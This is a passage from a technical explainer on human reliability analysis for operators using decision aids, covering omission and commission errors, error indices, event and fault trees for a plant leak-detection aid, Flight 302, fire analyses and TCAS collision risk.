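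The first product is the operator's own false alarm, and the second is the commission event. In screening, each healthy patient is one case, but a plant with no leak has no such natural unit. The analyst has to choose one, such as an eight-hour shift, that is short enough for two false alerts in the same unit to be rare. If the aid gives false advice in 20 of 1,000 shifts and operators follow it in 6 of those 20, p_F is 0.30. If they also isolate B without advice in one of the other 980 shifts, they isolate it in 7 of the 1,000 shifts in total.

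### The index t

Strigini and colleagues define an index, t, as the difference between the two conditional probabilities of human failure:

t = P(Hf | Mf) − P(Hf | Ms).

Replacing P(Ms) with 1 − P(Mf) in the basic equation gives a shorter form:

P(Hf) = P(Hf | Ms) + t × P(Mf).

For the 1,000 leaks, t is 0.41 − 0.02 = 0.39, and 0.02 + 0.39 × 0.1 is again 0.059. If t is 1, the operator is right exactly when the aid is right. If t is 0, the operator fails equally often whether the aid is right or wrong.

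This form also shows how much a better aid could help. Halving the aid's failures would cut the operator's failures from 5.9% to just under 4%, but no improvement to the aid could bring them below 2%, the rate at which operators fail after correct advice. Both figures assume that operators respond as before, but Strigini and colleagues warn that people may become less attentive if they notice the aid has improved.

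They call t an "importance index" or a "coherence index". The second name is safer, because t measures how closely the operator's errors follow the aid's. It doesn't measure the benefit of having the aid, since neither conditional probability refers to an operator working without one. If operators in the plant would miss 150 of the 1,000 leaks on their own, the aid prevents 91 failures. If they would miss only 40, it adds 19, but t is still 0.39.

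Strigini and colleagues give the example of readers who come to distrust the software and disregard it completely. For these readers, t is 0, but they may do worse than they would without the software because its marks distract them.

A large t can also arise when the aid has little influence, if the operator and the aid both struggle with the same cases. Patient Care's *mammograms meaning radiologists reign over computer*, a news report on a study of computer-aided detection, gives the share of cancers that doctors found with and without the software. Subtracting those shares from 100% gives the misses:

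| | Software marked the cancer | Software did not mark it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed without the software | 17.3% | 62.6% | 45.3 points |
| Missed with the software | 16.9% | 69.9% | 53.0 points |

The index t is 0.53, but only 7.7 of those 53 points appeared with the software. The rest of the gap was there when doctors worked without it, so the cancers it failed to mark were evidently harder for the doctors too. The software's benefit on the cancers it did mark was 0.4 points.

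### Total and excess error

The total error probability for the omission event is p_O, which counts every miss with a silent aid, whatever the reason. The excess is the part that would not have happened without the aid. Write m for the manual miss probability:

m = P(operator takes no action in time | the same leaks, no aid, C)

excess = p_O − m.

For unmarked cancers, the total is 69.9% and the excess is 7.3 points, so the doctors would have missed most of these cancers anyway. In Skitka's flying task, by contrast, nearly all of the total is excess, because students without the aid missed almost none of the events that it failed to announce. Commission events also have an excess. In the engine-fire study by Mosier and co-workers, it was 50 points, the difference between pilots with the automated checklist and those with the traditional one.

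The manual miss probability has to come from the same cases as the total. If an analyst took the 17.3% from the cancers that the software marked and subtracted it from the 69.9%, the excess would appear to be 52.6 points, about seven times too high.

Alberdi and colleagues showed 20 readers 60 sets of breast X-rays along with the output of cancer-detection software. The sets included 30 cancers, 20 of which the software had missed. On average, readers recalled only 52% of the cancers. The software might have misled them, or the cancers might have been unusually hard to see. To find out, the researchers gave the same X-rays to 19 other readers without the software. Those readers found significantly more cancers, and the difference was greatest where the software had failed to mark the cancer correctly. This suggests that the software caused some of the misses, though the researchers had not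 assigned readers to the two groups at random, so differences between the readers could explain part of the result.

It is better to have the same people judge the same cases with and without software. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed a study in which 50 readers did this with 180 mammograms.

With paired judgements, an analyst can see exactly which errors make up the excess. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*, sort decisions into eight patterns, according to whether the person's unaided judgement, the AI's output and the final decision are each right or wrong. When the AI is wrong, four patterns remain:

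| Unaided judgement | Final decision | Counts towards total error | Counts towards excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Yes | Adds |
| Wrong | Wrong | Yes | No effect |
| Wrong | Right | No | Subtracts |
| Right | Right | No | No effect |

The excess is the number of cases in the first row minus the number in the third, divided by the number of cases in which the AI was wrong. People sometimes reach the right answer after seeing a wrong one, as in the third row, perhaps because the wrong answer makes them look again. The 38 reversals that Rosbach and colleagues counted belong in the first row. Some of them may have had nothing to do with the AI, because people who judge the same image twice, two weeks apart, don't always give the same answer.

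The errors in the second row make over-reliance hard to measure. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, a 2025 paper, points out that reliance cannot be inferred when a person's first decision already agrees with the advice. A risk analyst can avoid this problem by using the total, which includes these errors whatever their cause.

The total is the right figure for an event tree or fault tree, because a leak that the operator would have missed anyway spreads just as much oil. With the cancer figures, using the excess instead of the total would understate the event's probability by a factor of almost ten. The excess can be used only alongside a separate event for manual misses, with both probabilities taken from the same leaks. Using the total alongside that event would count the manual misses twice.

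The excess is the right figure for judging the aid itself, for example when deciding whether to install it. That decision also has to include the cases in which the aid works:

change in misses = P(Ms) × (change when the aid succeeds) + P(Mf) × (change when the aid fails).

In the cancer figures, misses fell by 0.4 points when the software marked the cancer and rose by 7.3 points when it didn't. Taken at face value, this means the software increases misses overall if it fails to mark more than about 5% of cancers. That threshold is uncertain because the 0.4-point difference is so small.

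### Two completed records

Each event has a record containing its definition and conditions. Under the NRC's general method, a definition should include the criteria for success, the consequence of failure, the start and end of the action, the procedures, the cues and the time available. The records below combine those items with the conditions above, using invented details for the example plant.

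| Item | Omission event | Commission event (false advice) |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | Operator takes no action on a leak in A | Operator isolates B as advised and does not reopen it in time |
| Function lost | Stopping the leak | Cooling the reactor |
| Success | Operator isolates A within 20 minutes | B stays open, or the operator reopens it within 10 minutes |
| Start and end | From the start of the leak until isolation no longer helps | From the false alert until the reactor overheats |
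| True state | Leak in A | No leak |
| Aid's output | No alert, or an alert after minute 15 | "Leak in B: isolate B" |
| Belief about the aid | Operator believes it is working | Operator believes it is working |
| Other evidence | Pressure display shows a fall from minute 4; operator is also handling a routine pump change | Pressure and flow displays show normal readings for B |
| Time | 16 minutes from the first visible fall; operator needs 5 | 2 minutes to check the displays; 10 minutes to reopen B after closing it |
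| Earlier events | No other failures | One cooling pump is out for maintenance, so the reactor depends on B |
| Experience with the aid | Two years of correct alerts and no known misses | Two years of use, with one false alert eight months ago |
| Procedure | Check the pressure display every 10 minutes | Confirm a leak on the displays before isolating |
| Left out | Operator isolates B by mistake; known outages of the aid | Operator isolates B with no alert; misdirected advice |

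Let C₁ and C₂ stand for the circumstances in the omission and commission columns, from the operator's belief about the aid down to the procedure. The two total probabilities are then

p_O = P(no action within 20 minutes | leak in A, silent aid, C₁)

p_F = P(B isolated and not reopened within 10 minutes | no leak, false advice to isolate B, C₂).

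## Placing the events in event trees and fault trees

The omission event and the two versions of the commission event belong at different points in a risk model. An operator who follows false advice starts an accident in a plant that was working normally. The model therefore needs this event's frequency, which is the number of times a year the aid gives false advice multiplied by p_F. If the aid gives false advice once every two years and p_F is 0.30, operators start 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15 accident sequences a year, or about one every seven years.

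An omission event can happen only after a leak has begun. It is a failure on demand, meaning that a required response did not occur, so p_O enters the model as a branch probability. Following misdirected advice is also a failed response to a leak, so p_M is a branch probability too.

### Before, causing and after the initiating event

Risk analysts usually sort human errors by when they happen. In *Human Reliability Analysis*, slides for an International Atomic Energy Agency workshop, Szikszai (2015) gives the standard types: type A errors come before the initiating event, type B errors cause it, and type C errors come after it. Szikszai notes that type B errors are often errors of commission.

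| Error in the example plant | Type | Place in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer sets the aid's alarm threshold too high | A | A cause of the silent-aid branch |
| Operator isolates B on false advice | B | Frequency of an initiating event |
| Operator takes no action on a leak while the aid is silent | C | Branch probability after a leak |
| Operator isolates B on misdirected advice | C | Branch probability after a leak, with its own end state |
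| Supervisor fails to correct either response to the leak | C | Later branch |

The type of error depends on the state of the plant as well as on the advice. If a cooling pump has just failed and the aid wrongly reports the change in flow as a leak in B, an operator who isolates B makes an existing accident worse. That error is type C and belongs in the event tree for pump failure, with its own probability.

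Many risk models have no separate events for type B errors, because the plant records used to estimate an initiating event's frequency already include the times people caused it. Records from before the aid was installed cannot include accidents caused by its false advice, so the analyst has to add them. After the plant has run with the aid for some years, the records may include these accidents, in which case adding them separately would count them twice.

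### The event tree for a real leak

This event tree starts with a leak in A, and R marks a further split for later recovery. In the example plant, a vapour detector raises an alarm if oil escapes, and the shift supervisor can then stop the reaction and drain the oil before it ignites.

```
Leak in A
├── Known outage of the aid
│   ├── Operator isolates A in time → leak stopped
│   └── Operator does not isolate A in time → R
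└── Aid appears to be working
    ├── Correct alert: isolate A
    │   ├── Operator isolates A in time → leak stopped
    │   └── Operator does not isolate A in time → R
    ├── Silent
    │   ├── Operator isolates A in time → leak stopped
    │   ├── Operator takes no action [OMISSION EVENT] → R
    │   └── Operator isolates B by mistake → R, cooling also lost
    └── Misdirected alert: isolate B
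        ├── Operator isolates A in time → leak stopped
        ├── Operator isolates B [COMMISSION EVENT] → R, cooling also lost
        └── Operator takes no action → R
```

"Does not isolate A in time" includes the rare case where the operator isolates B instead. This keeps the tree short, but a full model would separate that case because isolating B also makes the plant lose its cooling.

The aid's output comes before the operator's response because the response probabilities are conditional on it. Write f for the number of leaks in A per year, u for the probability that the aid is in a known outage when a leak starts, and s and d for the probabilities that a working aid is silent or misdirected. If r_O and r_M are the probabilities that later recovery fails, then

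frequency of unrecovered omission events = f × (1 − u) × s × p_O × r_O

frequency of unrecovered commission events during leaks = f × (1 − u) × d × p_M × r_M.

Using the earlier figures (s = 0.09, d = 0.01, p_O = p_M = 0.40), 1,000 leaks with the aid in service produce 36 omission events and 4 commission events before any later recovery is counted. After a commission event, the supervisor has to deal with an overheating reactor as well as a leak, so r_M is probably higher than r_O.

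Szikszai explains how a wrong diagnosis can change a risk model. If the crew omits a necessary action, the probability of an existing human failure event rises. If the crew disables a needed system, the analyst adds the error under an OR gate at the top of that system's fault tree. A harmful unnecessary action may require new sequences in the event tree, while a harmless one only uses up time. An operator who isolates B during a leak in A both omits the necessary action and takes a damaging one, so the misdirected branch needs its own end state.

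Szikszai recommends finding possible wrong diagnoses with a "confusion matrix", a table that pairs each event that could happen with each event the crew could think is happening. The analyst rules out confusions that are not credible and uses expert judgement to estimate the rest. The same kind of table can list an aid's errors. For an aid that monitors six sections and names one at a time, the table has seven rows (a leak in each section, or no leak) and seven columns (an alert for each section, or no alert). Of its 49 cells, 7 are correct, 30 are misdirected advice, 6 are silence during a leak and 6 are false advice. The 30 misdirected cells may need to be divided further, because isolating some sections would do more damage than isolating others.

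### Known outages and silent aids

A known outage needs its own branch because the operator knows to search for leaks without the aid. The plant can also prepare for it, for example by having someone check the pressure display every two minutes instead of every ten. A frozen screen that still looks normal belongs in the silent branch until someone notices it has frozen.

If the analyst combines the two branches, the average failure probability applies only to one mix of cases. For example, if operators fail to isolate 15% of leaks during known outages and 40% when the aid is silent, and the two situations are equally common, the average is 27.5%. Halving the outages through better maintenance would raise that average, even though operators performed no worse in either situation.

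The manual miss probability m is also unsuitable for a known outage. It applies only to leaks that the aid does not flag, and those may be unusually hard to detect, as the unmarked cancers were for doctors working without software. An outage can coincide with any leak, whether it is easy or hard to detect.

People who normally use an aid may also have lost some skill at working without it. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a paper on human-AI teams in nuclear plants, Bye (2026) asks whether people can still step in after long periods of only monitoring. If they cannot, a failure rate from a plant that never had an aid would be too low for periods when the aid is unavailable.

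The operator's own search for a leak is a backup for the aid. NRC's *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (2005) tells analysts to include such backups for failed automatic responses, but to check that the action can make up for the particular way the automation failed. An operator can use the pressure display to search for a leak if the aid's software has crashed, but not if a power failure has shut down both the aid and the display.

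### The event tree for false advice

The first tree starts with a leak, so false advice given when there is no leak needs a separate tree. In that tree, a quench system can stop an overheating reaction by flooding the reactor with cold liquid.

```
False advice: isolate B (nothing is leaking)
├── Operator leaves B open, or reopens it within 10 minutes → no accident
└── Operator isolates B and does not reopen it in time [COMMISSION EVENT]
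    ├── Quench system works → reaction stopped
    └── Quench system fails → reactor may rupture
```

Strictly speaking, false advice is not an initiating event, because the plant is undisturbed until the operator closes a valve. An analyst can instead start the tree at the loss of cooling and calculate its frequency in a fault tree. Either way, if the aid gives false advice f_F times a year and the quench system fails with probability q,

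frequency of possible ruptures = f_F × p_F × q.

In a fault tree for an initiating event, only one input to each AND gate can be a frequency. The others must be probabilities, because multiplying two yearly rates gives a result in events per year squared, which has no meaning here.

The plant's risk model may already have an event tree for loss of cooling after a pump failure. The analyst can add the commission event as another cause, but some of the later branch probabilities may need to change. An operator who has just closed B on purpose may take the falling flow as a sign that the isolation worked, while an operator whose pump has failed will probably see the same reading as a problem. Nuclear fire analyses similarly treat operators' harmful responses to false indications separately.

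### The matching fault tree

The fault tree for the leak has "leak in A not isolated in time" as its top event. Any one of six combinations is enough to cause it.

```
Leak in A not isolated in time
└── OR
    ├── AND: known outage + operator does not isolate A
    ├── AND: correct alert + operator does not isolate A
    ├── AND: aid silent + operator takes no action [OMISSION EVENT]
    ├── AND: aid silent + operator isolates B by mistake
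    ├── AND: misdirected alert + operator isolates B [COMMISSION EVENT]
    └── AND: misdirected alert + operator takes no action
```

An AND gate combines each human event with a state of the aid because the event's probability applies only in that state. For the omission event, the gate gives 0.09 × 0.40 = 0.036 per leak when the aid is in service. If the analyst put "aid silent" and "operator takes no action" under an OR gate instead, the result would be 0.09 + 0.40 − 0.09 × 0.40 = 0.454, almost 13 times the correct value. The OR gate counts every silent aid as a failure to isolate the leak, although operators isolated 54 of the 90 leaks that the aid missed in time. It also applies the 40% miss rate to leaks that the aid flagged correctly, where operators failed only 2% of the time.

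The aid's states must be mutually exclusive, so that each leak belongs to exactly one. If the analyst defines "silent" loosely as "no alert for A", the 10 misdirected leaks count as both silent and misdirected. The 5 human failures among them are then counted twice, which raises the total for 1,000 leaks from 59 to 64. Fault-tree software normally treats basic events as independent, so it will also allow the aid to be silent and misdirected at the same time unless the analyst rules out that combination.

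Some aids change their advice during a leak. One workable rule is to classify the leak by the first alert that arrives early enough to use. If the aid names section B at minute 5 and changes this to the correct section, A, at minute 8, the rule classifies the leak as misdirected, and the correction becomes a cue for recovery. If an aid can name several sections at once, the model needs another state.

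The commission event must also appear in a second fault tree, for loss of cooling. It must have the same name in both trees so that the software treats it as one event. In the example, the probability of this event per leak is 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.004. If the software treated the two entries as independent events, it would calculate the probability of both as 0.004 × 0.004 = 0.000016, which is 250 times too low.

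NRC guidance recommends placing a human failure event close to the equipment or function it affects, so that a reader can see what the error does. It also favours separate events for subtasks whose failures have different effects or arise under very different conditions, which supports keeping the omission and commission events separate.

### Where recovery belongs

The analyst can include recovery in the definition of a human failure event or model it as a later branch in the event tree. Suppose operators receive 20 false alerts and isolate B after 10 of them. They reopen it in time in 4 of those cases and lose cooling in the other 6. If the event includes recovery, its probability is 6/20 = 0.30. If recovery has its own branch, the probability of isolating B is 10/20 and the probability of failing to reopen it is 6/10, which again gives 0.30. An analyst who starts with 0.30 and then multiplies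 by 6/10 gets 0.18, which is too low because it counts the four recoveries twice.

In the example plant, it makes sense for the event to include an operator's quick second look at the same displays. The vapour alarm is better modelled as a later branch, because it involves new evidence, a different person and other equipment, any of which could fail separately. The error rate has to match this choice, because a rate based on first responses includes no later corrections, while one based on final outcomes may include several.

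A later branch for recovery needs as much justification as any other human event. In NRC's words, "the failure to recover is merely another HFE", where HFE stands for human failure event. The guidance generally allows credit for recovery only if:

- the cues are clear and arrive in time
- there are enough people and enough time
- the crew has a procedure and training
- the equipment is available and safe to reach.

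If the crew tries one recovery and then another, the second attempt has less time and fewer people available, so its probability of failure should be higher.

Recovery is also harder when the error began with a wrong belief. Szikszai distinguishes slips, such as operating the wrong valve by accident, from mistakes, in which the person chooses the wrong action. Slips are easier to correct because the person still understands the situation. After a mistake, people tend to interpret new readings to fit what they already believe. An operator who isolates B because the aid reported a leak has usually made a mistake, so a recovery rate for slips would be too optimistic. The NRC guidance cites the Three Mile Island accident, in which a relief valve path stayed open for a long time despite new signs of the problem and the arrival of different people.

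### A proposal for AI branch points

The Nuclear AI Wiki proposes adding branches to existing event trees for whether the AI is correct and whether the operator follows it. These branches leave out the silent aid and known outages. They also leave out false advice in a healthy plant, because they come after an initiating event. An analyst can fix these problems by replacing "incorrect" with the separate aid states, replacing "follows or overrides" with what the operator does to the plant, and starting a second tree for false advice.

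According to the wiki, the results depend most on the AI's reliability and the operator's tendency to follow advice without checking it, both of which are uncertain. For example, lowering the assumed reliability from 99% to 98% doubles how often operators receive wrong advice and, if they respond as before, how often they follow it. The wiki recommends using pessimistic values for both inputs and checking whether the aid still reduces risk.

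If the event tree already has a branch for whether the AI is correct, applying the wiki's suggested SPAR-H multiplier for AI reliability could count that reliability twice. A multiplier would still make sense for the effect of the AI's track record on how carefully the operator checks.

The Nuclear AI Wiki's *SPAR-H* page makes a further claim, that the method cannot represent how operators depend on AI advice. SPAR-H starts with an error probability of 0.01 for diagnosis or 0.001 for carrying out an action, and has five levels of dependence between one human action and the next. The wiki argues that the probability of an operator error depends on three things together:

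- whether the previous action was correct
- whether the AI's advice was correct
- how the operator responded to the advice.

It calls this a fundamental limitation that would require a change to the method's structure.

The claim is right about SPAR-H's dependence levels, but an event tree can represent much of what they leave out. If earlier branches specify whether the previous action and the advice were correct, the analyst can calculate a separate SPAR-H probability at the end of each path. For the immediate decision, following the wrong advice is the error being estimated, so the operator's response to the advice is not an extra condition. The next action, such as reopening B, can depend on whether the previous action was correct, whether the advice was correct, and whether the operator followed it. These conditions give eight combinations, and each may need its own probability. The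 event tree can represent all eight, but SPAR-H has no rule for choosing their probabilities, because its dependence levels describe links between human actions.

The Nuclear AI Wiki's *HRA Methods Compared for AI-Assisted Operations* rates IDHEAS-ECA as partly able to handle the three-way dependence and ATHEANA as fully able. It recommends using ATHEANA to find dangerous situations, IDHEAS-ECA to analyse how people fail in them, and SPAR-H to calculate the probabilities. This leaves the final calculation to SPAR-H, which the wiki rates as unable to represent the dependence, so the analyst would still need separate paths in the event tree.

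Bye is less convinced than Hildebrandt that AI requires new methods. Bye suggests that AI support systems may introduce no failure modes beyond those of ordinary automation, because the human's role matters more than how the technology works. The trees for the example plant fit this view, since their gates would be the same for a simple pressure alarm. The type of AI affects the probabilities on the aid's branches more than it affects the gates. Bye points out that developers can, to some extent, check that a machine-learning algorithm gives the same output for the same input, whereas language models can make things up. Test results are therefore a better basis for the branch probabilities of a fixed leak-detection algorithm than for those of a chatbot.

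### Machine and crew failures on Flight 302

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. The aircraft had software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down if a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS used only the left sensor, which failed shortly after take-off and read 74.5 degrees, while the right sensor never read above 15.3. The accident record *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, lists a manufacturer's design fault and an inappropriate crew response as separate factors.

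In 2026, Jafarli and Al-Douri, in *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, analysed the crew's part with a crew response tree. This is a flowchart that begins with what the crew needs to achieve, here a stable flight and a safe landing, and splits at each task where they could fail. Using the airline checklist for a runaway stabilizer, they identified five tasks:

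1. Hold the control column.
2. Disengage the autopilot.
3. Disengage the autothrottle, which controls engine power.
4. Move two switches to cut electrical power to the stabilizer, the tail surface that MCAS was moving.
5. Adjust the stabilizer by hand.

The tree also includes a chance for the crew to recover if they do not use the cut-out switches, because they can briefly delay MCAS by adjusting the stabilizer electrically.

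Fault trees under the five branch points contain eight human failure events. The causes include ignoring a warning, misunderstanding the checklist and acting too late. Jafarli and Al-Douri calculated a probability for each cause and raised it for conditions such as stress. They then added the probabilities at OR gates and multiplied them at AND gates. For example, high stress and poor attention raised the probability of holding the control column incorrectly from 0.00029 to 0.0008.

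Jafarli and Al-Douri separated machine failure from crew failure by leaving the machine out of the tree. Every probability in the tree is conditional on the sensor and MCAS having already failed. This is a reasonable way to study the crew, but it cannot estimate how often such an accident would happen, because the tree has no frequency for the sensor failure and no probability that MCAS responds to it. They leave the failure modes of AI systems to future work.

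In the standard classification, the crew's errors were type C errors, made in response to a machine failure. They were not commission events in the automation-bias sense, because MCAS moved the stabilizer itself instead of recommending an action. The cockpit had no warning that the two sensors disagreed, which Jafarli and Al-Douri attribute to the airline not having bought an optional alert. Because this aircraft never had the warning, its absence would be a fixed condition when estimating the crew's error probabilities. A separate branch would be needed only if the warning were present but sometimes failed.

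Treating the machine as background also leaves out how its behaviour depended on the crew. The crew cut power to the stabilizer, so MCAS could not move it the next time it activated. But they had left the autothrottle on, and the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual wheel against the force of the air. They then restored electrical power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft went into its final dive. A full event tree would start with the sensor failure and include branches for MCAS activation before the crew's first response and after they restored power. It would also need separate probabilities for the manual adjustment with the autothrottle on and off, because at high speed even a crew that understood the problem might not have been able to turn the wheel.

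## How fire and collision-avoidance analyses make the same separation

Risk analysts dealt with both kinds of error long before AI aids, and in fire and collision-avoidance analyses they model the two separately. A fire in a nuclear plant can damage an instrument's cable, so that operators get no warning of a real problem or a warning of one that doesn't exist. An aircraft's collision-avoidance system can fail to prevent a collision, or its advice can lead a pilot into one.

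### Lost and false indications in a nuclear fire

The *EPRI/NRC-RES Fire Human Reliability Analysis Guidelines* (2012), from the Electric Power Research Institute and the NRC, give detailed guidance on fires. When cable insulation burns, wires can touch each other, touch earth or break, and the instrument they serve may go dead or show a false reading. The guidelines call it an error of omission if the operator gets no cue and so doesn't take a necessary action, and an error of commission if a false cue prompts a harmful one. Here the reliability analysts' terms are close to the automation-bias ones, because both errors begin with what the instrument showed or failed to show.

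A lost indication usually affects an event already in the plant's risk model, such as "operator fails to start auxiliary feedwater" (a backup water supply). The analyst keeps the event and checks whether the fire has removed the operator's cues. The analyst sets the error probability to 1.0 if all the cues are gone, or recalculates it for fire conditions if at least one instrument channel survives.

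Analysts usually have to add a new event for a false indication, because the ordinary model would not normally include an operator shutting down a healthy pump. EPRI and NRC call this an undesired action, meaning a well-intentioned action that makes the situation worse. The analyst can leave out the action if it doesn't make an accident more likely.

The same division applies when a plant installs an AI aid. An aid that stays silent changes the probability of "leak not isolated", a failure the model already contains, whereas false advice adds a failure that the model probably lacks.

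### Finding the instruments that could mislead

To find the relevant instruments, analysts first check the alarm response procedures for operator responses that would disable equipment in the risk model. They then go through the emergency procedures, note every decision that depends on a reading, and trace that reading to its instruments.

For example, one emergency procedure has operators stop certain cooling pumps if the reactor coolant pressure is above 275 pounds per square inch. If the reading is falsely high, they would stop pumps that the core needs. In another case, a false alarm indicates that a service-water pump has tripped, so the operators lock out a pump that was working.

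A fire could produce several false readings at once, and the combinations soon become unmanageable. Fifty instruments can fail singly in 50 ways but in pairs in 1,225. EPRI and NRC therefore limit the search. To meet Capability Category II, a grade of detail in the US standard for risk assessment, analysts need to consider only one failed instrument at a time. They can leave out an action if:

- it would take false readings of two different quantities
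- it would take false readings on several channels that measure the same quantity
- the procedure makes operators verify the reading first, and that check "will be effective given the fire scenario".

These rules exclude the pressure example because two gauges show the pressure, but they keep the service-water alarm because one false alarm is enough. According to the guidelines, experience suggests that few, if any, undesired actions in emergency procedures remain after this screening.

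The reasoning is that operators who see one gauge disagree with three others will suspect the odd one. But EPRI and NRC acknowledge that false readings become harder to recognize as more gauges deviate, and that the likelihood of multiple false readings depends on what the fire damages. Two gauges with cables in the same tray could easily fail together. The limit keeps the analysis manageable, but it is weak evidence that multiple false readings are rare.

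The guidelines give three ways to model an undesired action that remains:

- One event covers both the operator's mistake and the failure to correct it.
- Two events cover the mistake and the failure to recover separately. The mistake has a probability of 1.0 unless the analyst can justify a lower one.
- The false reading and the lost equipment enter the model as equipment failures, and only the recovery is a human event.

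Suppose a fire triggers the false pump alarm in 1 of 10 cases, and operators who have locked out the pump fail to restart it in time in 1 of 20. With two events, the probability of losing the pump this way is 0.1 × 1.0 × 0.05 = 0.005 per fire. The 1.0 means operators act on every false alarm. For an AI aid with no error data, setting p_F to 1.0 would be an equally cautious starting point.

### The assumption that operators check first

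Liu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Application of SPAR-H Method in Fire Human Reliability Analysis*, left harmful responses to false alarms out of their analysis for a Chinese nuclear engineering company. Plant staff had told them that operators have at least two different signals for diagnosing an accident and confirm that an alarm is real before acting on it. Liu and colleagues concluded that this would effectively prevent harmful responses. Leaving them out amounts to setting their probability to zero, whereas the default in the US guidelines is one.

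The US guidelines also allow analysts to rely on verification, but only for a particular action and only if the check would work in that fire. A general statement that operators confirm alarms isn't enough, since the fire might also have damaged the second signal.

Liu and colleagues have a better argument in their worked example. A fire cuts off direct-current power, the normal route for removing heat fails, and operators have 48 minutes to cool the core another way. The analysts reviewed the alarms and judged that acting on a false one would not make the situation worse. If that judgement is right, it doesn't matter whether the operators check an alarm before acting on it.

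The same example makes the general assumption look odd. Without a fire, the probability that operators would fail to carry out the cooling was 0.0006. With the fire, Liu and colleagues calculated it as about 0.02, allowing for extreme stress, a complex diagnosis, poor procedures and little training. Those conditions would surely also make it harder to check an alarm, but the probability of acting on a false alarm stayed at zero.

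Automation bias is a more basic problem for the assumption, because it consists largely of not making this check. Skitka's students followed most of the wrong directives despite having accurate gauges, and Parasuraman and Manzey found the bias in experts too. These findings don't show how nuclear crews respond to false alarms, and an alarm alone may be less persuasive than an instruction. But they do show that people don't always use the evidence in front of them. During a fire, plant staff may not do what they told interviewers they expected to do.

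Keeping the event in the model and testing several values would be safer. If operators skipped the check for 5% of false alarms, the probability of a harmful response to a false alarm would be 0.05. That is more than twice the 0.02 that the study calculated in detail for the failure to cool the core.

### Unresolved and induced collisions

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft by radio. When a predicted collision is 15 to 35 seconds away, it advises the pilot to climb or descend. If both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate so that one advises a climb and the other a descent. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) explains that TCAS only advises, and pilots are responsible for deciding what to do. TCAS resembles the leak-detection aid in that respect.

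EUROCONTROL's *Report on RA Downlink Contingency Tree Study* (2007), from the European air traffic organisation, sorts encounters between two aircraft by what happens with the system and what would have happened without it. (It uses the general name ACAS, for airborne collision avoidance system.)

| | No collision with the system | Collision with the system |
|---|---|---|
| **Would not have collided without it** | A: safe | B: induced |
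| **Would have collided without it** | C: resolved | D: unresolved |

An unresolved collision is one that the system fails to prevent and that would have happened anyway. An induced collision is one that the system causes. The risk ratio compares the risk with the system to the risk without it:

risk ratio = (B + D) / (C + D).

The unresolved part is D / (C + D) and the induced part is B / (C + D). A ratio of 0 means the system prevents every collision and causes none, 1 means it leaves the overall collision risk unchanged, and above 1 means it causes more collisions than it prevents.

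Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, published values for both parts. They simulated 500,000 encounters typical of US airspace and counted near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. When both aircraft had version 7.1, the results were:

| Pilots' response | Unresolved | Induced | Risk ratio |
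|---|---|---|---|
| Both follow the advice | 1.28% | 0.31% | 1.59% |
| One ignores it | 5.34% | 4.27% | 9.61% |

When one pilot ignores the advice, the unresolved part is about 4 times as large and the induced part about 14 times as large. Even advice that was sound when TCAS gave it can induce a collision if the other crew doesn't carry out its half of the manoeuvre.

### Two denominators for induced risk

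The unresolved and induced parts add up to the risk ratio because both are fractions of the collisions expected without the system. In its tree, EUROCONTROL needs conditional probabilities instead:

P(unresolved | collision course) = D / (C + D)

P(induced | no collision course) = B / (A + B).

It multiplies each by the probability of its condition and adds the results, as in the equations for times with and without a leak.

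The two denominators for induced risk differ by a factor of more than 300. In the US simulations, about 3,100 of every million encounters would have been near-collisions without TCAS. With TCAS and two compliant pilots, the percentages above imply about 40 unresolved near-collisions and 10 induced ones. The probability that TCAS induces a near-collision in an encounter that would not otherwise have been one is therefore 10 out of 996,900, or about 0.001%. An analyst who used the published 0.31% for this probability would predict about 3,090 induced near-collisions per million encounters, slightly more than the 3,060 that TCAS prevents.

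Induced near-collisions are very unlikely in any one encounter, but they make up a fifth of the near-collisions that remain because safe encounters are so common. EUROCONTROL illustrates the role of exposure with a man who wears a belt six days a week and braces on Sundays. The belt is five times as reliable, but if his trousers fall down, the belt is more likely to have failed because he wears it six times as often. False advice from a leak detector could matter for the same reason, since the plant spends nearly all its time without a leak.

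For one set of conditions in European airspace, EUROCONTROL calculated a risk ratio of 1.18%, of which 0.48 percentage points were induced. The system would therefore cause about 40% of the remaining collisions. The calculation assumed, among other things, that a controller was always present and that every aircraft reported its altitude.

The risk ratio also depends on the traffic. With version 7.0 and one pilot ignoring the advice, Espindle and colleagues report a risk ratio of 9.85% for US encounters and 23.1% for European ones. They attribute part of the gap to European aircraft climbing or descending more often, which makes their paths harder to predict. A risk ratio for an AI aid would likewise apply only to a stated mix of cases.

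These figures describe older software. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022), from the UN's civil aviation agency, introduced standards for a newer system, ACAS X. In simulations, the ACAS X version for large airliners cut the probability of a near mid-air collision by about 20% compared with TCAS 7.1. This single figure doesn't show whether unresolved and induced near-collisions both became less likely. For example, if the total fell from 50 to 40, unresolved ones could have fallen from 40 to 28 while induced ones rose from 10 to 12.

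### How the collision tree represents pilots

EUROCONTROL's diagram is effectively a fault tree, but it is called a contingency tree because aircraft can collide even when all the equipment works and everyone follows procedure. The tree includes an "exclusive OR" gate for causes that cannot occur together, which adds their probabilities without subtracting an overlap. This gate would suit the mutually exclusive states of an AI aid.

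A pilot may receive advice from the system, an instruction from an air traffic controller, or both. The tree gives each pilot one of five dispositions:

| Disposition | System's advice only | Controller's instruction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores both | No response | No response | No response |
| Heeds only the controller | No response | Follows controller | Follows controller |
| Heeds only the system | Follows system | No response | Follows system |
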